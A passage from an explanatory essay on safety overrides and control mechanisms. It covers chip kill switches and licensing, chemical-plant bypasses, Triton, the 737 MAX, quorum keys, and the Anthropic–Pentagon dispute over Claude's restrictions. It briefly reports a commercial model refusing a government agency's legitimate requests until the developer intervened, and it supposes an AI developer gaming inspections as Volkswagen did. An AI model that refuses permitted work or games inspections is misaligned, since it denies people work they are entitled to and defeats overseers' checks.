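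Nvidia's argument against kill switches is strong. Petrie's own list of threats includes someone stealing the signing keys, and an attacker who only wanted to cause damage could destroy the keys or cut the connection to the authoriser. Chips that can't be stopped remotely don't have this weakness. The argument is much less convincing against location checks because, as Transformer points out, measuring a delay requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. Interfering with the measurement might trigger an inspection of the owner, but the chips would keep working.

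Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not want to buy chips that report their location to the US government. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that the location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. But Huizenga's June text would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, so foreign customers have some reason to be sceptical. O'Gara and colleagues argue, though, that reliable location checks could remove the need to extend export controls to third countries, which would leave Nvidia with more customers.

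Nvidia's position on tracking has since changed. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that data centres can use to monitor and locate their chips. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can't disable a chip and that customers install it themselves. Jacobs thinks it is unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators can decline to use it.

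The chip industry kept lobbying against compulsory tracking in 2026. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the act's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. According to Infobae, he also said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it.

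In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, shortly before congressional hearings on its export compliance, the company extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the US. Nvidia would also inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery.

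TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. O'Gara and colleagues give a similar number as an example of what a leading developer uses to train just one model. Nvidia had not said how it would punish customers who didn't comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia hadn't given a starting date either, and that only the two newest of the three supported chip generations can prove cryptographically that they are genuine.

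Nvidia can pressure an established cloud company by refusing to sell it the next generation of chips, but a shell company that intends to disappear after one shipment has little to fear from this. The software also runs on the operator's own servers, so an operator that wants to deceive Nvidia has far more control over the software than over a block inside the chip. The requirement may therefore work best on companies that want to remain Nvidia's customers.

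### Foster's operating licence

Neither the Chip Security Act nor Fleet Intelligence would stop a chip from working in the wrong country. Foster, a former particle physicist who has also designed chips, wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he was planning a bill to track chips and keep them from starting up without the proper export licence. In November 2026 he announced a new proposal for 2027 that would require advanced processors to have an operating licence. Infobae reports that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. The Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which should help Foster get a hearing for his bill.

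These reports leave open how often a chip would have to check. If it checked only at start-up, an operator could keep an unlicensed chip working by never switching it off, whereas Petrie's countdown would eventually stop the chip. But more frequent checks would make honest operators more dependent on the authoriser. It is also unclear whether the licence would be in hardware or firmware. Firmware would be quicker to introduce, but smugglers would have a stronger reason to attack it if it held Foster's licence rather than a location check, because breaking the licence would make a useless chip work.

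Under Foster's proposal, the Chinese regulators' suspicion would also be correct for any chip covered, because the chip would contain a switch that depended on someone else's permission. A buyer in India or Brazil might reasonably ask what would happen to its data centres during a trade dispute with Washington. Petrie suggests that a licence could require joint approval from several independent parties. This would prevent the US from licensing chips on its own, but if every party had to agree, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

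## Overrides, master keys and who may use them

If a chip stops because one of several governments refused to sign its licence, the owner needs someone with the authority to restart it. Nearly every control needs an authorised override like this. The workshop's spending check needs one for maintenance, because a half-installed update could approve or block the wrong payments. It also needs one for false alarms, such as the fault that counted Swedish kronor as euros, and for emergencies, such as a flood in the workshop when the only suitable pump costs 9,000 euros.

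An attacker trying to get past a well-built check will therefore look at the override first. The override suspends the control by design, so the attacker doesn't have to find a flaw, and the payment it releases looks authorised in the log. Like Anderson's programs that are exempt from a check, the override becomes part of the security apparatus, along with the people who can use it. The attacker may not need to steal a key, because a convincing story about a flooded workshop might persuade whoever holds it to use it.

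People who have no authorised way to suspend a control have more reason to defeat it, as some factory workers do with machine guards, so leaving out the override doesn't solve the problem.

### Suspending a safety system in a chemical plant

Chemical plants have a lot of experience with overrides. A plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. A separate safety instrumented system detects dangerous values and shuts equipment down, for example by closing a valve when the pressure in a reactor gets too high. The international standard for these safety systems is IEC 61511.

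Suppose a pressure sensor needs recalibrating. During the work it would send false readings and shut the reactor down, so the plant has to bypass it, which means telling the safety system to ignore it for a while. A typical procedure goes like this:

1. The technician files a request that names the sensor, the reason and the expected duration.
2. A supervisor who isn't doing the work approves the request, after checking which other protections are out of service that day.
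3. The operators arrange substitute protection. One of them might watch a second pressure gauge the whole time, with instructions to shut the reactor down by hand at a certain reading.
4. An operator activates the bypass, and its time limit starts to run. If the work takes longer than planned, the technician has to ask again.
5. The technician reconnects and tests the sensor. An operator then removes the bypass, and both sign the log.

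In a Kenexis podcast on the standard, Ed Marszal, the safety consultancy's president, insists on the time limit and the substitute protection. If they are missing, a bypass meant for an afternoon's work can become permanent without anyone deciding it should.

IEC 61511 also requires plants to protect the bypass switch against unauthorised use, for instance with key locks or passwords backed by management controls. Kenexis compares several ways to do this. A separate locked switch for every sensor easily meets the standard, but it is expensive and bulky, and staff have to find the right key each time. Many plants combine a software switch on the operator's screen with a single physical key switch marked "bypass enable". The safety system ignores a sensor only if both switches are set, so a faulty message from the ordinary control system alone can't suspend the protection. Even a dedicated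 screen for the safety system needs the same precautions, because it can fail too.

Kenexis also limits what a bypass can reach. According to its *bypass safety instrumented functions*, operators can usually bypass a sensor but not the valve or the shutdown command. If the temperature sensor detects danger while the pressure sensor is bypassed, the reactor still shuts down. The workshop could likewise have its override release one particular order for 9,000 euros while the check still examines every other payment.

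Bypasses during start-up and shutdown are harder to justify. These are the most dangerous periods in a process plant, yet Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?* notes that plants suspend safety systems during them and leave the sequence of steps to manual procedures and the operator's discretion. One practical reason is that a sensor that checks for normal flow will report a fault before anything is flowing, but suspending the safety systems reduces automatic protection when the plant may need it most.

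### A key in the wrong position

Kenexis points out that someone can leave the "bypass enable" key switched on for far too long. A similar lapse helped attackers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. They broke into the plant's network and reached its Schneider Electric safety controllers. The security company FireEye described the attack that December and called the malware Triton.

Each controller had a physical key switch. In the normal position, the controller ran its safety program and was meant to refuse changes to it. In the programming position, engineers could load new code over the network. Someone had left the key in the programming position, and the attackers loaded their own code.

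The attack failed because the attackers' code caused a fault, and the controllers shut equipment down, as fail-closed devices should. This happened in June and again in August, and investigators found the intrusion only after the second shutdown. In 2022 US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack. Nobody was hurt, but the attackers could have used their control of the safety system to disable the protection and then create a dangerous condition in the plant.

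The key was only one of the failures, since the attackers had already got through the plant's other defences, but it was the one barrier that nobody could move remotely. A metal key stays wherever the last engineer left it, so the plant needs an alarm that sounds when the key has been in the programming position for longer than the work permit allows. The workshop can do better, because its override is software and can expire automatically. If the bank's permission covers one order and lapses at midnight, the finance director can forget about it without leaving the limit suspended.

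### When the pilots couldn't overcome the control

Boeing's 737 MAX had the opposite problem, an automatic control that was too hard to override. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to stalling. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

In October 2018, on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing another 157 people.

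The pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut the power to the motor it used to move the horizontal tail, and then move the tail by turning a wheel by hand. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had to diagnose a system they didn't know existed. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew apparently restored the power so that the motor could help them, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

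The US aviation regulator let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the sensors indicate a stall, and never more strongly than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

A chemical plant can usually stop safely, so its designers can make the override slow and let the system shut down if there is doubt. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state. The workshop's purchasing agent is much more like the chemical plant, because a blocked payment normally causes a delay of a few hours. If an AI system were balancing a power grid, a check that stopped it because of one faulty sensor could cause the accident it was meant to prevent, and the operators would need an override that works within seconds.

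### Five keys, three needed

The workshop could give its override to the finance director alone. Then a thief would need only her key, and nobody could buy the pump if she were on a plane. The company could instead issue keys to the finance director, the workshop manager, the bank, the insurer and an outside auditor, and require a quorum (a minimum number who must agree) of any three.

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a way to split a secret number among five people so that any three can recover it. The secret's owner draws a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person one other point on the curve. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points, so two people learn nothing about the secret. Three points determine the parabola, and with it the secret. (The real scheme applies the same idea using arithmetic with remainders.) Once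 three people combine their points, however, the complete secret exists on some computer, where a thief could copy it. For an override, it is usually better if each holder signs the request separately and the check counts the valid signatures.

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. A thief needs at least three of the five:

P(misuse) = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

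The 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. Now suppose that each holder is unavailable 10% of the time, again independently. The override fails if at least three are unavailable, because only two or fewer remain:

P(failure) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

With a single key, the figures would be 5% and 10%, so the quorum is much better on both measures. Other quorums give up one kind of protection for the other.

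| Keys needed | Chance of misuse | Chance that the override fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

These figures depend heavily on the keys being stolen independently of one another. If the company keeps all five in the same make of security module, one flaw in the module could expose every key. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this, and the total risk for each key is still 5%. The chance of misuse then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. In the extreme case, where a thief always gets either all the keys or none, the chance is 5%, the same as with a single key.

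Availability suffers in the same way. A 2% chance that a network failure makes all five holders unreachable would raise the failure rate from 0.86% to about 2.5%, even if each holder were still unavailable 10% of the time overall. Emergencies make this worse, because the storm that flooded the workshop may also have cut off the people who could release the money for a pump.

The keyholders' independence also depends on who can put pressure on them. Five employees of the same company can lose their jobs if they refuse to sign, so for an insurer that wants protection from the company, their keys are closer to one key than to five independent ones. The company would find it harder to pressure the bank, the insurer and the auditor. Five agencies of one government would have a similar weakness to the five employees, because a single order from the top could reach all of them.

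### Clipper, doormats and wiretaps

Governments have asked for master keys before, mostly to read encrypted messages. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and let the authorities decrypt them with a court's permission. The plan was to split each chip's key into two halves and store them at separate government agencies, so decrypting a call would have required both agencies to release their halves.

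The National Security Agency designed Clipper and kept its encryption method secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, examined how the chip behaved and found that users could disable its mandatory control, the government's access, and still use the encryption. By then the government had committed itself to the design. Few people bought the devices, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

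The debate returned when Apple and other companies made encryption standard on phones and in messaging apps. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson and fourteen other computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze, argued against any legal duty to give the authorities access. Good encryption software often deletes a key right after using it, so that a later thief can't decrypt old messages. Guaranteed access would require someone to keep such keys or an equivalent, and whoever kept them for millions of people would become an extremely attractive target. The access mechanism would also make systems more complex, which tends to add flaws. And if a company had to open messages for the US government, it would struggle to refuse China.

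In 2024, US officials and news reports revealed that a hacking group called Salt Typhoon, which the US government links to China, had broken into several American telephone companies. A 1994 US law requires these companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the intruders had copied some information connected with such court orders, along with customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. China denied involvement. The published evidence doesn't establish that the intruders got in through the wiretap systems, and they would have done a lot of damage even if those systems hadn't existed. But the case confirmed the prediction that a system built for lawful access would attract foreign spies.

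### A key that can only stop

A key that can only stop an AI system exposes less than one that can read data. Someone who stole enough keys to halt the purchasing agent could interrupt its work but couldn't read the company's contracts or copy the model's weights. The company would notice immediately, and could issue new keys and restart the agent. Spies, by contrast, can copy call records for months before anyone finds out, and the telephone companies can't retrieve the records that Salt Typhoon took.

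This reply is convincing for a single workshop, but Nvidia's objection that kill switches are a gift to hackers is stronger for a key that can stop a million accelerators. A hostile state might use such a key only once, during a crisis, and a criminal could demand money for not using it. Several of the arguments in *Keys Under Doormats* also apply, because a stop key adds complexity and raises the question of which governments may use it.

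The key must not be able to do anything except stop the system. If the stop command travels through a maintenance connection that can also install software, a thief who takes over the connection may be able to read the data. Petrie's chip licence avoids most of this danger because it can do little except extend a chip's allowance.

The workshop's override is different again because it releases money. The company could therefore let any two of the five holders stop the agent but require four to raise its limit. With the probabilities above, the holders would almost always be able to stop it, and a thief would have only a 0.003% chance of raising the limit. But there would be a 2.3% chance that a thief could stop purchasing, and an emergency payment would fail about one time in twelve. That is probably a good trade-off for a workshop, but it might not be for a hospital's supply of medicines.

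### The developer as key holder

Usually, only the developer can override the safeguards inside a hosted AI model. If the model refuses a legitimate request, the customer can't override the refusal, but the developer can offer vetted customers a version with different safeguards.

Anthropic puts different controls on the commercial and government versions of its language model Claude. The details became public through a lawsuit, most fully in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version has trained-in restraints, monitoring that can intervene in real time, and a usage policy that customers accept. Since March 2025, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used a separate version called Claude Gov. Its monitoring records a risk score for each request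 but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Its usage policy allows activities such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

The order also describes a case in which a customer had the wrong version. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial model, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the CDC and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. In effect, a safeguard against misuse had blocked legitimate requests, and the developer overrode it.

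This kind of override is much broader than a bypass in a chemical plant. It applies to a customer rather than a single action, and it has no obvious end date. It also depends on how well the developer vets its customers. Anthropic released Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, first to selected partners for defensive work and later to parts of the government. This kept the model away from most criminals, but it also let a private company decide who could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

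### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

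The military understandably worries about depending on a supplier's permission. Under Secretary Emil Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two restrictions. That would be an override with a single key holder, outside the military, who might be unreachable during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

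Anthropic could not have enforced the two restrictions by technical means, and its usage policy was only a contractual limit. According to evidence the government didn't rebut, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model that runs on the department's systems, or see what the department asks the model to do. An update would require a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving.

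On 27 February 2026 President Trump nevertheless ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the court held that Anthropic did not fit this description. The court also found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

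On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law is broader, because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even with good intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

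The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This concern has some technical basis, since neither inspection nor testing can rule out an unwanted refusal. But the same is true of every other developer's model, so the concern doesn't explain very well why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

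The ruling could also affect suppliers that keep a working off switch. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review think the government could now designate a software provider merely because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. If they are right, a developer that keeps a shutdown capability, perhaps because another government may order it to use one, could lose its US defence business. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials raised a related objection in an October court filing. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

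On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

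### DJI takes down its fences

Anthropic lost customers because it wouldn't give up a restriction, but the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, gave one up voluntarily. For about ten years, its drones had used satellite navigation to enforce no-fly zones around places such as airports and power plants. The drones would not take off in these zones or fly into them. Pilots with permission to fly there, including police and firefighters, could ask DJI to unlock the zone.

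On 13 January 2025 DJI ended this enforcement in the United States. The app now shows a warning that the pilot can dismiss. DJI said it had introduced the zones voluntarily, when regulators had few rules for small drones. By 2025 the US aviation regulator required most drones to broadcast their identity and position, which makes it easier to find a pilot who breaks the rules. DJI also said that waiting for an unlock had delayed public safety agencies in lifesaving work.

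The main argument against the change is that many drone owners don't know the rules. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, called it a remarkable shift in safety strategy and expected it to have the greatest effect on pilots who know little about restricted airspace. The old zones weren't complete protection either. They were still in force four days before the announcement, when a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and forced it out of service.

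Flying near an airport without permission remained illegal, but US law had never required DJI to enforce the zones. DJI could therefore remove the control for all its American customers with a software update that needed no second signature.

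## What became of mandatory interlocks in factories and vehicles

DJI was free to drop its no-fly zones, but the owner of a factory machine or a diesel truck may not lawfully remove its safety guard or exhaust filter. Many owners have removed them anyway. These controls are much older than AI agents, and figures exist for several of them on how often people defeated them and what happened next.

### Guards that workers defeat

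The foreman's workshop probably has a milling machine with a sliding door in front of the cutter. An interlock stops the cutter when someone opens the door and keeps it from starting until the door is shut. The interlock protects the operator's own hands, so the operator has a reason not to disable it.

German accident insurers began to doubt this in the early 2000s. Their inspectors kept reporting severe accidents on machines with defeated guards, but the accident statistics had no category for them. A study published in 2006 by the predecessor of DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, put the share of safeguards defeated on metalworking machines at about a third, a figure people still quote.

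That figure is an estimate by experts rather than a count of safeguards. In 2004, 940 people filled in a short questionnaire. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were attending training courses. On average, they estimated that just under 37% of safeguards were defeated, permanently or temporarily. The companies' own safety specialists estimated just under a third. The researchers would have preferred a full count, but the metal industry had about 133,000 member companies.

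Later publications dropped the qualification. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) said the study had "shown" a rate of around 37%. *A new app* (2018), from the insurers' Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (IFA), applied "around a third" to stationary machinery in general, though the survey had covered only metalworking. The estimate may well be close to the truth, but it is based on what well-informed people believed about one German industry in 2004.

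The second part of the 2006 study is more informative about motives. Inspectors completed a detailed questionnaire about 202 defeated machines, often together with the operator. Most were fairly new, with 58% dating from 1995 or later. When asked how defeating the guard helped them, 23% of operators mentioned faster work and 12% a better view of what the machine was doing. About 9% said the job required it. That answer has some support, since 30 to 40% of the machines whose guards were defeated for automatic operation or setup offered no safe way to do that work with the guard in place.

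Defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average, and in nine cases out of ten workers could quickly undo the change, for instance before an inspection. In 69% of cases where workers had defeated a guard for a special task, they left it defeated when normal production resumed. Employers tolerated the practice in almost 60% of cases and expected it in about 14%. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to do it.

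The operators also thought the risk was small. They rated the added danger at 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, whereas the inspectors rated it at 4.2. DGUV attributes the difference to experience, since a worker who has reached past a defeated guard a thousand times without injury concludes that nothing will happen. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, although the defeated guards did not necessarily cause all of them.

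### A second survey

The institute repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022, this time in all industries. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that the 839 respondents, most of them safety specialists, estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, and permanently on 10%. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 37%, because the first survey asked about safeguards and the second about machines, and the mix of industries was different. For wood and metal companies, the closest match to the first survey, the English edition gives 39.6%, while the German edition, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, gives 29.6%. One of them must contain a misprint, and only the German figure would suggest progress in the industry. Of the respondents, 57% thought defeating had become less common over ten years and 19% thought it had become more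 common.

Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63%), setting up (52%) and repairs (51%) as the tasks for which people defeat guards. About 45% said movable guards, such as the milling machine's door, were defeated frequently or permanently. Only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in but don't block the view or need opening and closing. DGUV attributes the difference to light barriers being less of a hindrance, though they may also be harder to defeat.

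Managers' tolerance of defeated guards seems to matter a great deal. Where managers had tolerated them at least occasionally, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. DGUV reports that 36.8% of the tolerant companies had had an accident caused by a defeated guard, against 17.9% of the others. However, the same person answered all the questions for a company, and someone who has just dealt with an accident may be more aware of both the defeated guards and the managers' tolerance of them.

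The number of injuries is uncertain too. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) repeats an estimate of about 10,000 a year in Germany, some of them fatal. The survey can't confirm that number because it asked only whether a company had ever had such an accident.

### Designing away the motive

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, treats defeat as something designers should expect. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines defeat as a "reasonably foreseeable action", by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses the interlock. It has a chapter called "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat". European law already required manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and KANBrief argues that defeat is foreseeable if a guard obstructs the work.

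The standard uses a method for rating this incentive that IFA also offers as an app. Somebody who knows the machine goes through every guard, every operating mode and every task, including cleaning and fault-finding, and answers these questions:

1. Is the task permitted in this operating mode?
2. Can the worker do it without defeating the guard?
3. What would the worker gain by defeating it, such as speed or a better view?

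If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the machine isn't safe, since even a minor gain counts as an incentive. A separate DGUV guide recommends involving the machine's future operators in the check, which makes sense because a designer may not know how often a machine jams.

KANBrief puts the remedies in order: remove the incentive to defeat the interlock, then make it harder to defeat, then detect when someone has defeated it. For the milling machine, the manufacturer could add a set-up mode in which the cutter turns slowly with the door open, but only while the operator holds down a switch. It could then give the door and its interlock switch a matching code. ISO's highest category has more than 1,000 codes, so a spare part from another machine is unlikely to work. Finally, the machine's computer could raise an alarm if the machine has finished fifty parts and the door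 has apparently never opened.

The same questions could be asked about the workshop's purchasing check. If the foreman regularly needs a part on a Saturday and no one can approve it until Monday, he has a motive to find another way to pay, and a stronger check would not remove that motive.

### Half a million diesel pickups

Workers who defeat machine guards put themselves at risk, whereas a diesel truck owner who removes the emission controls gets the benefits while other people breathe the exhaust.

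A modern diesel pickup has filters and catalysts in its exhaust, software that adjusts the engine to produce less pollution, and a diagnostic system that turns on a warning light if any of this fails. Owners remove the controls to avoid the cost of maintaining them, to save fuel or to get more power. Jacobs (2026), in *Feds Won’t Pursue Criminal Charges Against Tuners for OBDII Tampering Anymore*, adds that owners blame the equipment for breakdowns. Specialist companies sell them parts and software, known as aftermarket defeat devices, that disable the controls. Some of these devices also keep the warning light off.

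EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated that in about ten years people had removed all the emission controls from more than 550,000 heavier pickups, around 15% of those built with them. Over their lifetimes, these trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, as much as adding nine million intact pickups.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based the number on sales records from 26 companies it had investigated. It counted each copy of the software as one truck, because the sellers restrict each copy to a single vehicle to protect their sales. EPA considered this restriction reliable enough to use for the count. The true number of altered vehicles is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out sellers EPA hadn't investigated, other kinds of vehicle, and trucks with only some of the controls disabled. EPA therefore warned that the estimate was not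 a national rate. The hosts of an EPA (2023) podcast mentioned one enforcement employee's guess that as many as 40% of all diesel trucks might be affected, but they gave no data for it.

The Clean Air Act covers nearly everyone involved in disabling a vehicle's pollution controls. After a vehicle is sold, no one, whether owner or mechanic, may knowingly remove or disable its emission controls. The Act also bars anyone from making, selling or installing a part whose main effect is to defeat those controls, if they know or should know that the part is meant for that use. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $48,192 per vehicle for a manufacturer or dealer and $4,819 for an individual. These provisions don't prohibit driving an altered truck, but many states do.

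EPA mostly pursued the sellers of defeat devices. According to the 2020 report, just over 70 civil cases had dealt with more than a million devices, or about 14,000 per case, which the agency could not have reached by finding the trucks one at a time. *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (National Law Review, 2026) reports 189 concluded cases in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, only 17 of them criminal, with penalties of over $61 million.

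Vehicle and engine makers have cheated as well. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and fully ran the emissions controls only during them. In 2024 the engine maker Cummins agreed to a settlement of about $1.7 billion after the government accused it of building defeat devices into engines for Ram pickups. An AI developer that wanted to pass an inspection would have the same advantage as Volkswagen, because it would know its product far better than the inspector did.

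### Washington loses interest

In 2025 and 2026 the federal government stopped enforcing part of the law on defeat devices, though the law itself did not change. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emission controls. In January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over defeat devices. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations.

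Earlier prosecutions had used a ban on tampering with any required "monitoring device", which the government took to include a truck's diagnostic system. Blanche adopted the theory that such violations are only civil offences. Career prosecutors and EPA's lawyers had concluded otherwise, according to internal records reviewed by CBS News. In July, *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) reported pardons for nine more people.

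The Justice Department said it would continue to seek civil penalties, but in December 2025 EPA had announced a "Compliance First" approach, which puts quick compliance ahead of punishment. Reichley (2026) reports in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* that public health advocates were alarmed, while the industry argued that truckers and parts makers had needed clearer and more workable rules.

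The industry's complaint that the rules are unworkable has some merit. Many diesel trucks need a fluid that helps clean the exhaust, and if it ran out or a sensor wrongly reported a fault, the software could slow the truck to a crawl within hours. This is a fail-closed control, and a driver stranded by a faulty sensor has a strong reason to disable it. In August 2025 EPA asked manufacturers to change the software of existing trucks so that they slow down much more gradually, and said that new trucks from model year 2027 would have to avoid sudden, severe losses of power. In ISO 14119's terms, this removes part of the motive to defeat the control, but dropping the prosecutions lowers the legal risk for anyone who still wants to do so.

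### The car that wouldn't start without a belt

Truck owners had to wait years for a sympathetic government. American car drivers got rid of an interlock in 14 months.

From August 1973, nearly all new cars sold in the United States had an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required it in cars without automatic protection such as airbags. Some manufacturers had proposed the interlock because it was cheaper than airbags.

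The seat-belt interlock led more people to wear belts. The researcher Leon Robertson observed drivers in several cities and found belts in use in about 59% of 1974 cars, which had the interlock, compared with 28% of 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. About four in ten drivers of the 1974 cars had still found some way around the interlock. For example, drivers could unfasten the belt after starting the car, because the interlock checked only at the start.

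Many drivers hated the seat-belt interlock. The sensor in the passenger seat could mistake a dog or a bag of groceries for an unbelted person, and a fault could leave a driver stranded. Drivers complained to Congress, which in October 1974 prohibited NHTSA from requiring belt interlocks or any warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds.

In the early 1980s fewer than one in six American drivers wore a seat belt. Use rose after 1984, when states began to fine people for not wearing one, and has now reached about 90%. Congress lifted the restriction on buzzers in 2012, and in January 2025 NHTSA published a rule requiring a warning that continues until the front-seat occupants buckle up. The ban on requiring interlocks remains. Warnings that people could ignore, backed by fines, eventually achieved more than the interlock that kept the car from starting, but this took decades, and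 many people died unbelted in the meantime.

### Checking every driver for drink

A similar dispute is under way over technology to prevent drunk driving. The infrastructure law of November 2021 directed NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver, without the driver having to do anything such as blow into a tube, and then prevents or limits driving. The law cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that this could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year.

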